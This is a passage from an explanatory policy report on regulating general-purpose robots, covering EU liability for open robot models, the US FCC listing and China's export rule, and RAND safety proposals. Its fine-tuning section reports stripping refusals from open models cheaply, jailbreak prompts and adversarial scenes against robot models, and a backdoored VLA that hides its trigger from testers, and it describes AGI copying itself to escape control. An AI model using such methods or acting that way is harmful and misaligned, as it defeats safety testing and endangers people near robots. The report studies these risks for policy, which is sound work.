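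She can easily fine-tune a model herself. According to Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, lighter forms of fine-tuning can run on one high-end consumer graphics card. She doesn't have to test the result, even if she shares it. One fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, *GR00T N1.7: bimanual YAM fine-tune on MolmoAct2 data*, was made for a pair of robot arms and three kinds of task. Its creator compared its predicted movements with recorded ones, and openly states that there are no results from a real robot. A model can do well on that comparison and still fail in use, because the recordings don't show what would happen after the model made a mistake.

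Nobody can reliably recall a model like this. The publisher can delete its own copy but has no access to anyone else's. Other people also convert and repost models, as somebody did with π0 in *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, which is labelled as unofficial. The altered GR00T model had 139 downloads in one month. Suppose that these went to 139 people, and that each had an independent 99% chance of deleting the file if asked. The chance that every copy would disappear is

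0.99¹³⁹ ≈ 0.25

or about one in four. For a model with 10,000 downloads it is practically zero, and a single remaining copy is enough for someone to post it again.

When the hobbyist installs the model on her robot, the Machinery Regulation exempts her, as a private owner, from a manufacturer's duties. The company that made the robot remains responsible for the robot as sold, and its risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the company advertises the robot to developers, it can hardly claim that it could not foresee owners installing downloaded models, even ones it never approved.

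Selling a robot body without its software isn't an easy way around the law either, because the regulation's definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for its manufacturer's intended application. It is less clear whether the definition covers a machine whose manufacturer had no particular application in mind and expected buyers to supply their own.

If she built the robot herself, the law would in theory be stricter. The regulation counts anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use as a manufacturer, and the exemption for private owners covers modifying a machine, not making one. Read literally, the regulation would require her to assess the risks of her home-built humanoid and attach a CE mark, while a neighbour who bought a more powerful robot and modified it would have no such duty. An inspector would be unlikely ever to check.

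Now suppose the robot scalds a visitor. The hobbyist isn't selling robots, so the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to her, and the visitor has to claim under ordinary national law. In France, people can be liable for harm caused by things in their keeping, but in many other countries the visitor would have to prove that the hobbyist was careless. The European Commission proposed a law to make such claims easier when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The visitor could instead sue the robot's maker, if the robot was defective when it was sold, or perhaps the company that published the model.

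### What the open-source exemptions cover

A company's liability for a model it gives away depends partly on why it did so. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a model as a hobby is exempt, but a business that builds the student's model into a robot and sells it is liable for the model's defects.

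Companies that publish robot models are harder to classify. Physical Intelligence gives models away but also works with partners to adapt them, and GR00T runs on Nvidia's own chips. A court might treat these releases as part of a business. If so, Nvidia's statement that users bear the risk wouldn't block the visitor's claim, because the directive doesn't let companies exclude liability to an injured person by contract.

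The directive also treats the files that control a 3D printer as products. Its exemption for open-source software may not cover these files, so a company that publishes printable robot parts to attract customers could be liable if a printed leg snaps. A university that shares the same files outside any commercial activity probably couldn't be held liable.

The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts open-source software outside commercial activity. According to its explanatory text, one sign of commercial activity is that the developer uses the software as a platform to make money from other services. Organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy, and face no fines. A robot company that uses open components must check that they don't make its product less secure.

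The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply if somebody puts the system on the market as high-risk AI. Open systems must also already comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules. The Commission has yet to write the AI requirements for machinery, and how they affect open-source systems will depend largely on whether it includes an exception for them.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and it isn't clear that a model whose main output is movement counts as one. If it does, an open licence frees the developer from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common approximation for the computing that goes into a model is

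operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 3 billion parameters, like GR00T N1.7, would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Ten thousand hours of robot recordings, at 50 observations a second and 1,000 tokens per observation, would provide only about 1.8 trillion. Small robot models are therefore unlikely to come close. The threshold may be a sensible measure for chatbots, but a robot can hurt somebody even if its model is small.

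All of these exemptions require a licence that lets people freely use, alter and share the software. Apache 2.0 clearly meets this requirement. Google's Gemma terms, which apply to part of π0, forbid certain uses, so a release under them may not qualify.

### Does fine-tuning remove a robot's safeguards?

There is good evidence that open distribution can bypass safety testing for language models. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, writes that users made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release. Removing the safety features of Llama 2, he writes, cost about $200 in server fees. He explains that the kind of training that teaches a model to refuse can also teach it to comply. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning a chatbot on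 ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken its refusals, though by less than harmful data did.

There is much less evidence for robot models. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that people could use fine-tuning to remove a robot model's guardrails, but it bases this on an analogy with chatbots. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which manipulative prompts got past the guardrails of robots controlled by language models. They add that an attacker might design a visual scene that leads a VLA to do something dangerous. These attacks don't alter the model's weights, so they don't show how fine-tuning would affect its guardrails.

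Robot models may also have few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Developers train models such as π0 and GR00T mainly to imitate demonstrations, and the announcements of π0 and GR00T N1.7 don't mention any training to refuse. Some developers, including Google, put the refusals in a separate supervising model. An owner who controls the whole system could leave that model out without any fine-tuning.

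Altered robot models can also contain hidden triggers, which are at least as bad a problem for testing. In 2025 Xueyang Zhou and colleagues reported training a VLA to respond to one. The model did its tasks about as well as before until the trigger appeared, and then it nearly always failed. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably pass the model. Good test scores therefore wouldn't prove that the altered models people share on Hugging Face are harmless, though they may all be.

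### The case for publishing robot models

Openness makes independent testing possible. Nguyen and colleagues could include π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in RoboColosseum, which provided some of the best evidence about what robots can do, because anyone can download those models. They had no results for Google's or Figure's closed models. A regulator trying to find out whether a closed robot model is safe faces the same problem.

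Researchers also need a model's weights to study its internal workings. The Physical AI Safety Institute used openly available models to study how VLAs represent concepts, and a company's remote service normally wouldn't allow that kind of research. As far as the institute knows, dedicated funding for the safety of robot models "rounds to zero", and researchers with so little money can't train their own models. They may not be able to afford many robots either, and a 3D-printed humanoid is cheaper to repair after a failed experiment than a commercial one. The institute also says the small size of open robot datasets may limit one method of studying the models, which is an argument for publishing more data.

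Open models also reduce the power a few suppliers could have over robot users. An owner with an open model can switch suppliers and keep camera images at home instead of sending them to a company's server. Open designs and software also let people keep repairing a robot after its maker fails. eWeek reports that K-Scale Labs, which had offered a humanoid for $8,999, shut down after it couldn't raise the money to manufacture at scale.

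Physical Intelligence also argues that no single company will solve the remaining problems of robotics, and that open language models have already led to many new uses and research methods. This is plausible, but the company gains when outsiders build on its model.

Today's open robot models probably add little risk. They fail at most unfamiliar tasks, few people own a capable robot, and a criminal can usually find a person or a simpler machine to do the job. This argument seems right for elaborate plans but weaker for a single harmful task that someone trains the robot to do, since π0.5 did much better in RoboColosseum on tasks it had been trained for. Even then, that person could often program a conventional robot to do the same thing, so the open model adds convenience more than a new ability.

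### When openness becomes more dangerous

Each new model needs its own argument that it is too weak to be dangerous, because a developer can't take back a release that turns out to be more capable than expected. A released model may also become more dangerous later, because people can train it on more data or combine it with better robot hands or a better planning model.

Aguirre thinks that releasing AGI openly would be one of the most irresponsible acts in history. Somebody would soon remove its guardrails, he argues, giving criminals and terrorists an expert in every field. Worse, the AGI could acquire resources and copy itself, and would be as hard to eradicate as an invasive species. He accepts that AGI could also help defenders, but argues that the United States and its allies would gain less than their enemies because they already have excellent experts. This seems to overlook that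 defenders often have too few people, even when those people are excellent. Many robot makers haven't fixed flaws already reported to them.

His argument is stronger for embodied AGI in one respect. Defenders can use AI to patch software, but a patch can't protect a person from a robot already in the room. Keeping the model closed wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as he points out, people have often copied, leaked or stolen AI models. The developer of a closed model would also have to protect the copies running on customers' robots, which is harder than guarding a server.

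Some benefits of openness are possible without publishing everything to everyone. A developer could give independent testers access to the weights before a general release, though this would do less for researchers without connections or for owners who want to change supplier. For the robot models of 2026, the case for publishing looks stronger than the case against. The case for publishing would weaken quickly if an open model could reliably do unfamiliar tasks on a cheap, strong robot body.

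### Is the body still a checkpoint?

A downloaded model can't pick up a knife without a robot, and robots are easier to count and harder to copy than models. It might therefore seem safe to regulate the robots and let models circulate freely.

This works to some extent at present. A company that sells a humanoid in the EU has to address the risk that it falls or hits somebody, whichever model runs it. Few companies make strong humanoids, so authorities know which ones to check. Makers can also build in limits that a new model can't override, such as weak motors or a separate speed controller.

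Printed robots get round the seller, but so far they are smaller or weaker. Treat a robot as a uniform rod, as before, and the energy of its fall is half of its weight times its height. For Asimov v1 that is

½ × 35 × 9.8 × 1.2 ≈ 210 joules

compared with about 600 joules for Nvidia's reference humanoid. A fall from Asimov could still injure a toddler. But somebody who wanted a strong robot would find it easier to buy one than to print one, since motors and gearboxes that can lift a person are expensive and hard to make at home.

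Testing a robot's body is a much less effective way to check its behaviour. A test of force or stability can't establish what the robot will do with a kettle after its owner installs another model. Limits on strength also do little to prevent spying, since even a small robot can carry a camera. The value of hardware testing also depends on who can change the control software. If the speed limit is only a number in an open file, the owner can edit it as easily as the model. A limit built into the motors or wiring is much harder to remove.

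Authorities also can do little about the robots that people already own. A humanoid that passed its assessment in 2027 may still work in 2032, when free models could be far more capable. If its owner installed one of those models, no new seller would be involved, so no new assessment would take place.

### Which tests still apply

The amount of safety testing that open distribution bypasses depends mainly on who assembles the robot. The table covers the EU from 20 January 2027, for a robot that counts as machinery.

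| Test or duty | A company sells a robot with a downloaded model | An owner installs the model on a bought robot | A hobbyist also builds the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of the whole robot | Required | Not required for the owner's changes | Required on a literal reading |
| Outside check of self-evolving safety systems | Required | Covers only the robot as sold | Required on a literal reading |
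| Assessment of force, stability and stopping | Required | May not hold if the control software changes | Required on a literal reading |
| Minimum score for the model's behaviour | None | None | None |
| Product liability for injuries | The company is liable, even for defects in free software | Covers defects in the robot as sold, and perhaps the model | Perhaps for the model, parts or files |

A company that builds a robot on a free model must still assess the robot, and special rules for risky uses still apply. For example, Nvidia's *GR00T H N1.7* is an open model for medical robots, but EU medical-device law would still require an outside assessment before a company could sell a surgical robot that uses it there.

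Private owners can legally bypass most of the safety assessment, although downloading a file can't strengthen a robot's frame. They can then no longer rely on the original maker's tests of how the robot behaves. No EU law set a pass mark for that behaviour, so open distribution bypasses voluntary testing more than official testing. The United States has even less official testing to bypass.

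## How are the United States and China restricting advanced robots on security grounds?

The United States and China both cite national security for their restrictions on advanced robots. Since July 2026 the United States has barred most new foreign-made models of home humanoids from its market, though no American law requires a safety test before a home humanoid goes on sale. In November China announced a licensing rule for exports of high-performance legged robots.

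### How a radio rule came to block robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States. For a robot with Wi-Fi, this used to be mainly a check on radio emissions. But the FCC also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and nothing on it can receive a new authorisation. The list began in 2021 with equipment from named companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and now also includes whole categories of foreign-made products, such as drones and routers.

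On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House told the FCC that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose such a risk. The FCC (2026) added them to the list the next day. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to carry out such determinations and doesn't let it change the list on its own.

The agencies gave two main reasons. They said relying on foreign robots creates a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security. They also said hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Their evidence includes a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Researchers have found similar flaws in robot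 vacuums and humanoids.

### Which robots the listing covers

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, from another law firm, sets out the agencies' definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that must:

- be able to move or navigate on the ground;
- operate at a distance from a human operator, on commands or in response to its sensors;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
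- contain a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls navigation, data collection or remote commands.

These conditions are easy to meet, since almost any Wi-Fi connection is fast enough. An industry insider told Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, that the leading Chinese robot vacuums and lawnmowers sold in North America fit the definition. In August the FCC said that automated warehouse vehicles may be covered even if they only follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

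The definition excludes connected cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots that stay in one place. It therefore covers a pair of arms on a wheeled base but not the same arms on a table, even if the same VLA controls both.

"Foreign-produced" doesn't mean Chinese. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose a company in Texas assembles a humanoid from $20,000 worth of parts, including $8,000 worth of Japanese motors and gearboxes. Its American content is

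(20,000 − 8,000) ÷ 20,000 = 60%

so the robot is foreign-produced. Parts from allied countries get no special treatment.

Sidley points out that coverage depends only on where the hardware comes from. The definition mentions AI model weights only as one kind of software that a covered robot might run. A robot with enough American parts can run a downloaded Chinese model without being covered, while a German-built robot running an American model needs special approval.

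Sidley compares the listing with the Commerce Department's narrower rule on connected cars, which applies only to products linked to China or Russia and takes effect gradually by model year. The robot listing applied to every foreign country at once, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes it as widely understood to target technology produced in China.

### Old models, updates and Pentagon approval

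The listing applies only to new models. According to the FCC's fact sheet, retailers can still import and sell any robot that the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using the robots they own. But a model still waiting for authorisation on 28 July gets no exemption, even if its maker had already built up stock. The listing doesn't affect sales to the federal government, though Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* reports that a separate measure bars Unitree from defence contracts.

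Robots with known flaws can therefore stay on sale, and the listing could have prevented their makers from fixing those flaws. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred even minor changes to equipment on the Covered List, and Sidley says this would have included security patches for robots authorised earlier. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived the bar for software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029, but hardware changes are still barred. If the FCC let the waiver lapse, older robots could go unpatched, even though the rule is meant partly to prevent hacking.

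The maker of a new foreign model has until 1 January 2028 to ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) for a "Conditional Approval". The company must name its owners and directors, list the robot's parts and their countries of origin, and identify who is responsible for software updates. It must also explain why it doesn't make the robot in the United States and submit a plan to start doing so, with dates and figures for hiring, investment and factory space. Sidley says the Pentagon enforces these commitments by ending approvals and permanently barring companies from applying again.

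The documents Steptoe lists don't include a hacking test or a test of the AI's behaviour. The Pentagon may look at both in its wider review of security risks, but the published requirements focus far more on factories. Building robots in the United States would make the supply more secure without making the robots harder to hack.

Some foreign makers have received approval. The first approvals for ground robots went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawnmowers, according to the review site Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals*. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been granting approvals in batches since September. The FCC also gave the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American factories, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs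 on robotics imports* (2026). The listing looks more like a licensing system that strongly favors American production than a total ban.

### Tariff talks and Congress

The FCC listing doesn't cover the fixed arms that weld cars and load machines, but a second American measure could. On 28 October President Trump signed a proclamation finding that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. The finding allows him to impose tariffs or quotas under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

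Trump has not yet restricted robot imports on national security grounds. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026) reports that he ordered officials to negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, a deadline that Mintz puts at about 26 April 2027. He could later choose tariffs, quotas or a programme to encourage investment in American factories. The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports* notes that no tariff takes effect automatically when the period ends.

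The finding followed a Commerce Department investigation that lasted more than a year. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the department concluded that the United States imports most types of robot and industrial machinery, makes less of this equipment than it uses, and leaves some of its manufacturing capacity idle. The department also warned that equipment from certain foreign companies poses cybersecurity risks because it processes sensitive data.

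American manufacturers would bear much of the cost of a tariff. They installed almost 38,500 factory robots in 2025, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robot industriali, Trump li dichiara minaccia alla sicurezza USA* (2026). Large car and aerospace companies often buy their heavy robot arms from FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa or KUKA, which are all based abroad. No American company offers comparable hardware, so a tariff could raise the cost of making cars and aircraft in the United States for years before an American supplier emerged. The government seems aware of this, since the Commerce Department has already eased steel and aluminium tariffs for certain industrial robots and parts, according to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026).

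Members of the US House of Representatives were pushing for a review of the security risks of Chinese robots, according to an August bulletin from Shenzhen's trade-promotion centre. A review alone wouldn't block any sales. The FCC listing and the October proclamation both rest on older laws that Congress didn't write with robots in mind.

### What needs a licence to leave China

China's commerce ministry and customs agency issued their rule on 30 November, and it takes effect on 29 December 2026. It adds certain legged robots to China's list of dual-use items, goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on that list, which took its present form in December 2024, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) explains.

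IT之家 has published the full Chinese text. A robot is controlled if it meets any one of these thresholds:

| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
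| Communications | Radio set or satellite | Radio set or satellite |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Longest range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

An ordinary stair is lower than 30 centimetres, so a robot dog can climb stairs without needing a licence. English reports translate the key term in the communications test as "radio", but the Chinese word normally means a dedicated radio set. If the term also covered Wi-Fi, nearly every legged robot would be controlled and the other thresholds would be pointless.

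The rule also covers some joints, which are units that combine a motor, gears, a position sensor and control electronics. A joint needs a licence if it is specially designed for a controlled robot, has a maximum torque (turning force) above 200 newton-metres, and delivers more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. For example, a specially designed joint that produces 210 newton-metres needs a licence if it weighs 2 kilograms (105 newton-metres per kilogram) but not if it weighs 2.5 kilograms (84 newton-metres per kilogram).

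A ministry spokesperson said the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that China would approve applications that meet its requirements. *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, as saying the rule could reduce the risk of such robots appearing in regional conflicts.

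### Are humanoids exempt?

China's export controls on robots don't cover those with one or two legs unless they can be joined into a robot that is controlled, such as a pair that locks together to make a four-legged machine. Other two-legged humanoids need no licence, however heavy or fast they are. A humanoid on an ordinary wheeled base isn't covered either, because the rule defines a legged robot as one that uses legs to move. The ministry's text therefore supports AP's report that finished two-legged humanoids appear to be broadly exempt, and not a Straits Times headline that said China was curbing exports of humanoids.

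The exemption doesn't extend to software or technology, where the controls apply to items specially designed for legged robots of every type. The four kinds of software are:

- robot operating systems;
- simulation systems;
- platforms that link robots with local computers and the cloud;
- systems for collecting data and training models.

The ten kinds of technology include dexterous hands, motion control, task decision-making and the coordination of robot swarms. The only exception is for motion and operation control technology used in basic research.

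It isn't clear how these two parts fit together, since a humanoid can't walk without its software. The sensible reading is that software already installed on an exempt robot can leave China with it. Updates are harder to classify. If Unitree sent a new version of a robot's operating system to a laboratory in California, the FCC's waiver would allow it, but the Chinese rule, read literally, would require an export licence. The ministry could avoid delaying urgent security patches by stating that ordinary updates don't need one.

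### The two measures compared

| | United States: FCC listing | China: export licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | New foreign-made ground robots entering the American market | High-performance legged robots leaving China, some joints, and software and technology for all legged robots |
| Test | Where the maker builds the robot, and the share of American parts | What the robot or joint can do, or what the software or technology is for |
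| Main exemptions | Models authorised before the listing; fixed robots, drones, cars and medical devices | Most one- and two-legged robots; motion and operation control technology for basic research |
| Who can approve | The Department of War | The commerce ministry |
| Stated aim | Prevent spying, hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers | Protect national security and limit the spread of military technology |
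| In force from | 28 July 2026 | 29 December 2026 |

Chinese companies can freely export a new model of an ordinary humanoid robot, but they need Pentagon approval to sell it in the United States. A new Chinese robot dog that runs at 25 kilometres an hour would need permission from both governments.

### Is this security or protectionism?

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of misusing national security to justify protectionism and demanded that it withdraw the listing, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* (2026). Some American supporters openly welcome the protection. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as entrenched in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment had become in networks. It also praises the "protected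 commercial market" in which American companies can now build secure, affordable and open robots.

The rule is evidently meant both to prevent hacking and to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The hacking risk is real, but if it were the only concern, regulators would have little reason to ask how many square feet of factory a company plans to build, or to treat Swedish lawnmowers like Chinese ones. The second aim explains these features better. It is doubtful that protection from foreign competition will make robots affordable, since it removes some of the cheapest competitors. Laboratories that have relied on inexpensive Chinese robots can keep buying the old models but may have to pay more for the next generation.

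Opinions differ on how much the listing matters to Chinese companies. In an August note, Han Kun (2026) argued that it would do far more harm than ordinary trade controls to companies that depend on American sales and frequently update their products. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at Omdia, expects a "minimal" overall effect on Chinese humanoid makers, many of which already expected little from the American market and are looking to Europe instead. If he is right, the listing will make Europe's rules more important but won't make these robots safer.

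China's rule could also hurt its own manufacturers. Su told AP that the rule may stop some of them from selling their best robots abroad, and that some may move production overseas to avoid it. Unitree earns more than 40% of its revenue outside China, and its shares fell by over 8% the day after the announcement. UBTech said the rule had not directly affected its business so far. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, expects a limited effect even on Unitree, because many of its robot dogs are small, light research models.

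Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China wants to keep selling ordinary robots while controlling the most capable ones, along with core components and software. The Chinese rule fits that explanation better than retaliation, because it applies to every destination and does not cover the humanoids that the FCC blocked. There is still some reason to suspect retaliation. The commerce ministry had threatened to respond to the American listing, and on 5 August it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to another bulletin from the Shenzhen centre. The robot rule also gives China something to bargain with.

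### What do the rules do for safety?

The American listing addresses one real danger, that a government could force a manufacturer to use an update to take over robots it has sold. Keeping out new Chinese models limits how many robots in American homes China's government could take over this way.

But a robot's country of origin is only a rough guide to its security. The listing wouldn't stop an American manufacturer from selling robots that all have the same password. If fewer manufacturers remained in the American market, each could have a larger share, so a flaw in one manufacturer's robots could leave more of the robots in use vulnerable.

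China's thresholds at least measure what a robot can physically do, but the ministry chose them with military uses in mind, not the safety of people nearby. The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 60-kilogram robot dog at 19 kilometres an hour (5.28 metres a second), that is

½ × 60 × 5.28² ≈ 840 joules

and the robot needs no licence if it stays below the other thresholds. A 10-kilogram robot dog that reaches 20 kilometres an hour has only about 150 joules and does need one. The export rule also doesn't restrict sales inside China, where any safety benefit has to come from domestic product rules and standards.

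Neither country's security rules address how a robot's AI behaves. Under these rules, an American company could put a poorly tested model in a home humanoid built mostly from American parts, and a Chinese company could export a humanoid that ran the same model.

### Could China's rule reach open robot software?

The FCC listing covers finished devices, not software files or parts sold separately, so it hardly affects open software. Someone in the United States can still download a Chinese AI model for robots, and could probably import motors, 3D-print a frame and build a humanoid for personal use.

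The Chinese rule could have a much larger effect. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to publish a free program that trains robot dogs in simulation. The program fits the ministry's description of controlled software, and the announcement does not distinguish between software a company sells and software it gives away. China's Export Control Law covers supply to foreigners by Chinese companies and citizens, as well as shipments across the border, so putting the program on a public website could count as an export.

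American export rules generally exclude software that is freely available to the public. The Chinese announcement has no such exception, and its exception for basic research covers one kind of technology, not software. A more general Chinese rule may protect published software, but the company would be wise to ask the ministry before uploading anything.

Some open software probably falls outside the controls. For example, a VLA that mainly controls arms, such as the Chinese model LingBot-VLA v2, isn't specially designed for legged robots. It's less clear whether the controls cover a model trained to make a humanoid walk, because the announcement doesn't mention model weights. Officials might treat the weights as motion-control technology, as part of a robot operating system, or as neither. UA.News, relaying a report by Channel NewsAsia, says the controls include specialised software and technology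 for training AI models, which describes training tools more clearly than the finished model.

A licence is also a poor fit for open publication, because exporters normally have to say who will receive an item and how they will use it, and a public download has no particular recipient. A cautious company might publish only inside China or stop publishing. Foreign researchers would then lose a chance to inspect the software that runs many of their robots. A foreign army would lose less, because it could keep using and improving any version it had downloaded before 29 December.

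## What rules have been proposed for robots with general intelligence, and would they work?

Most proposals for robots with general intelligence come from researchers. Legislators have mainly written bills about powerful AI in general or about the robot industry. In the US Congress, for example, one bill would create a commission on American competitiveness in robotics, and another would stop the federal government from buying AI-equipped humanoids from certain foreign entities, according to The Robot Report. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a May 2026 survey, reports few comprehensive frameworks for humanoids of any kind and little agreement on how much risk is acceptable in a home.

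### RAND's three layers

The RAND paper on hijacked robots has some of the most detailed proposals that deal with AGI directly. Vermeer and colleagues arrange them as a pyramid with safe design at the base. A robot should work safely near people, cope with damage and software faults, and go somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room, when it can no longer do its job. The middle layer is security against hackers and anyone who opens up the robot to disable its safety features. Safe design mainly depends on responsible makers, so the top layer is law, to deal with the others.

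Their example policies include:

- No AGI in the software that controls a mobile robot. A narrower AI would do the navigation and the job itself, though an AGI could help to create it.
- No AGI may build or download a robot's controller without direct human authorisation and supervision.
- Robots may receive wireless signals only from authorised sources, and software updates only at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
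- Some robots would have limits on speed, range of motion and turning force. A robot that lifts elderly people might have a weak grip so that it can't pinch them.
- Robots would carry receivers through which authorised people could redirect them or shut them down, and through which transmitters at places such as oil refineries could warn them to keep away.
- Robots would announce their location and status to people and machines nearby.

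Vermeer and colleagues would also ban weapons on civilian robots. They would consider banning fully automated systems that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justified the extreme risk. They might ban robots that combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing for AGI from some sensitive places, or closely regulate them elsewhere. They offer these rules as examples for discussion and say that putting them into practice would need careful work.

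The rule on wired updates would stop an attacker from installing new software over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. But it would not prevent the malicious update that RAND warns about. An attacker who broke into the maker's update server could still send a malicious version to the charging stations, and each robot would install it the next time it plugged in. Makers would also have to sign updates digitally and test them on a few robots before releasing them to the rest. The rule would also delay urgent repairs. If robots plugged in once a day at evenly spread times, half of them would still have a flaw 12 hours after the maker released the fix.

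Shutdown receivers involve a similar trade-off. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory called Convergent Robotics to test physical AI by attacking it, point out that keeping a fleet permanently connected to a network creates security and privacy problems. Without a connection, people might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to turn the robots off. If 1,000 technicians each reached ten robots a day, shutting down 100,000 would take ten days. A receiver that can only stop the robot safely seems worth having, because an attacker who captured it could cause disruption but couldn't direct the robot. RAND's version would also let authorised people direct the robot, so a hijacker could do much more with it.

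Whether the rule on human approval would work depends on how carefully people check what they approve. Anthropic's Claude has already written software for a robot dog while a researcher approved its commands. Someone who approved every command without reading it would be authorising the AI's actions with little real supervision.

### Only the functions the job needs

Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and its maker should have to justify any extras. A robot that loads a dishwasher in a flat without stairs needs arms but not legs. It may not need a microphone if its owner can give it instructions by phone. The principle also applies to computing power, since a robot whose processor is too weak to run an AGI model is less useful to an attacker who has such a model.

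The rules would depend on where the robot works. A robot vacuum cleaner would face few restrictions in an ordinary home and more on a military base, and would be banned from the Oval Office.

This is probably RAND's best idea, because it limits the damage even when nobody notices that something has gone wrong. But people want general-purpose robots because they can do jobs nobody listed in advance. A maker that gives the purpose as "housework" could justify legs, strong arms, cameras and a fast processor. The limit on computing may also become less effective. If developers learn to fit the same ability into smaller models, a processor that is too weak to run a dangerous model today could run one in a few years.

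Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge such problems. They expect some makers to follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose, and they doubt that inspections could keep up with large numbers of robots. They also find few, if any, broad restrictions without economic costs. They propose a dedicated authority to weigh these costs, and cite American aviation regulators as an imperfect model. They argue for starting now, while there are few robots and designs and standards are cheap to change.

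### Testing the robot and naming someone responsible

Perlo and colleagues cover more kinds of harm than RAND does. They sort the risks into four groups and check how far American, British and EU policy already covers those risks for classic robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents, the technologies most similar to physical AI.

| Group | Risks | Existing policies for the related technologies |
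|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm, accidents | At least partial |
| Informational | Loss of privacy, misinformation | At least partial, except on misinformation from self-driving vehicles |
| Economic | Job losses, inequality, concentration of power | Largely missing |
| Social | Discrimination, unclear responsibility, lack of trust, attachment to robots, transformation of society | At least partial, but largely missing for attachment and transformation |

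They also look for more specific gaps in the rules. No suitable process exists for certifying robots that can move freely through homes, schools and shops, and they think laboratories that now test materials and locks can't realistically be expected to judge a robot's AI. The rules for monitoring robots after sale are also vague. EU law requires that people can always correct a machine, but it doesn't specify whether that means stopping a movement or sending out a new model. Their claim that two EU laws contradict each other on safety data is less convincing. One requires makers to keep the data for a year and the other for at least six months, so a maker that keeps it for a year satisfies both.

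They make five recommendations:

1. Governments should fund much more research on the safety of physical AI, including tests of the whole process from camera image to movement and of many robots working together.
2. Robots should have to pass a safety evaluation before public use. Each would come with a document that states how the developer trained it, how it scored and where it is meant to work. The law could then confine it to those settings.
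3. Industry should write new standards faster than legislators can. These should require a "black box" that records what the robot sensed, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident.
4. Governments should settle who is liable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers a model, since it makes a named organisation legally responsible while a car drives itself.
5. Governments should draft plans for mass job losses before they happen, and decide who would qualify for help. They should also consider taxes to counter the concentration of power, and places where robots should not interact with people at all.

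Certification would probably change the most, and it would also be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails at a chore less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At five minutes each, that takes

3,000 × 5 ÷ 60 = 250 hours

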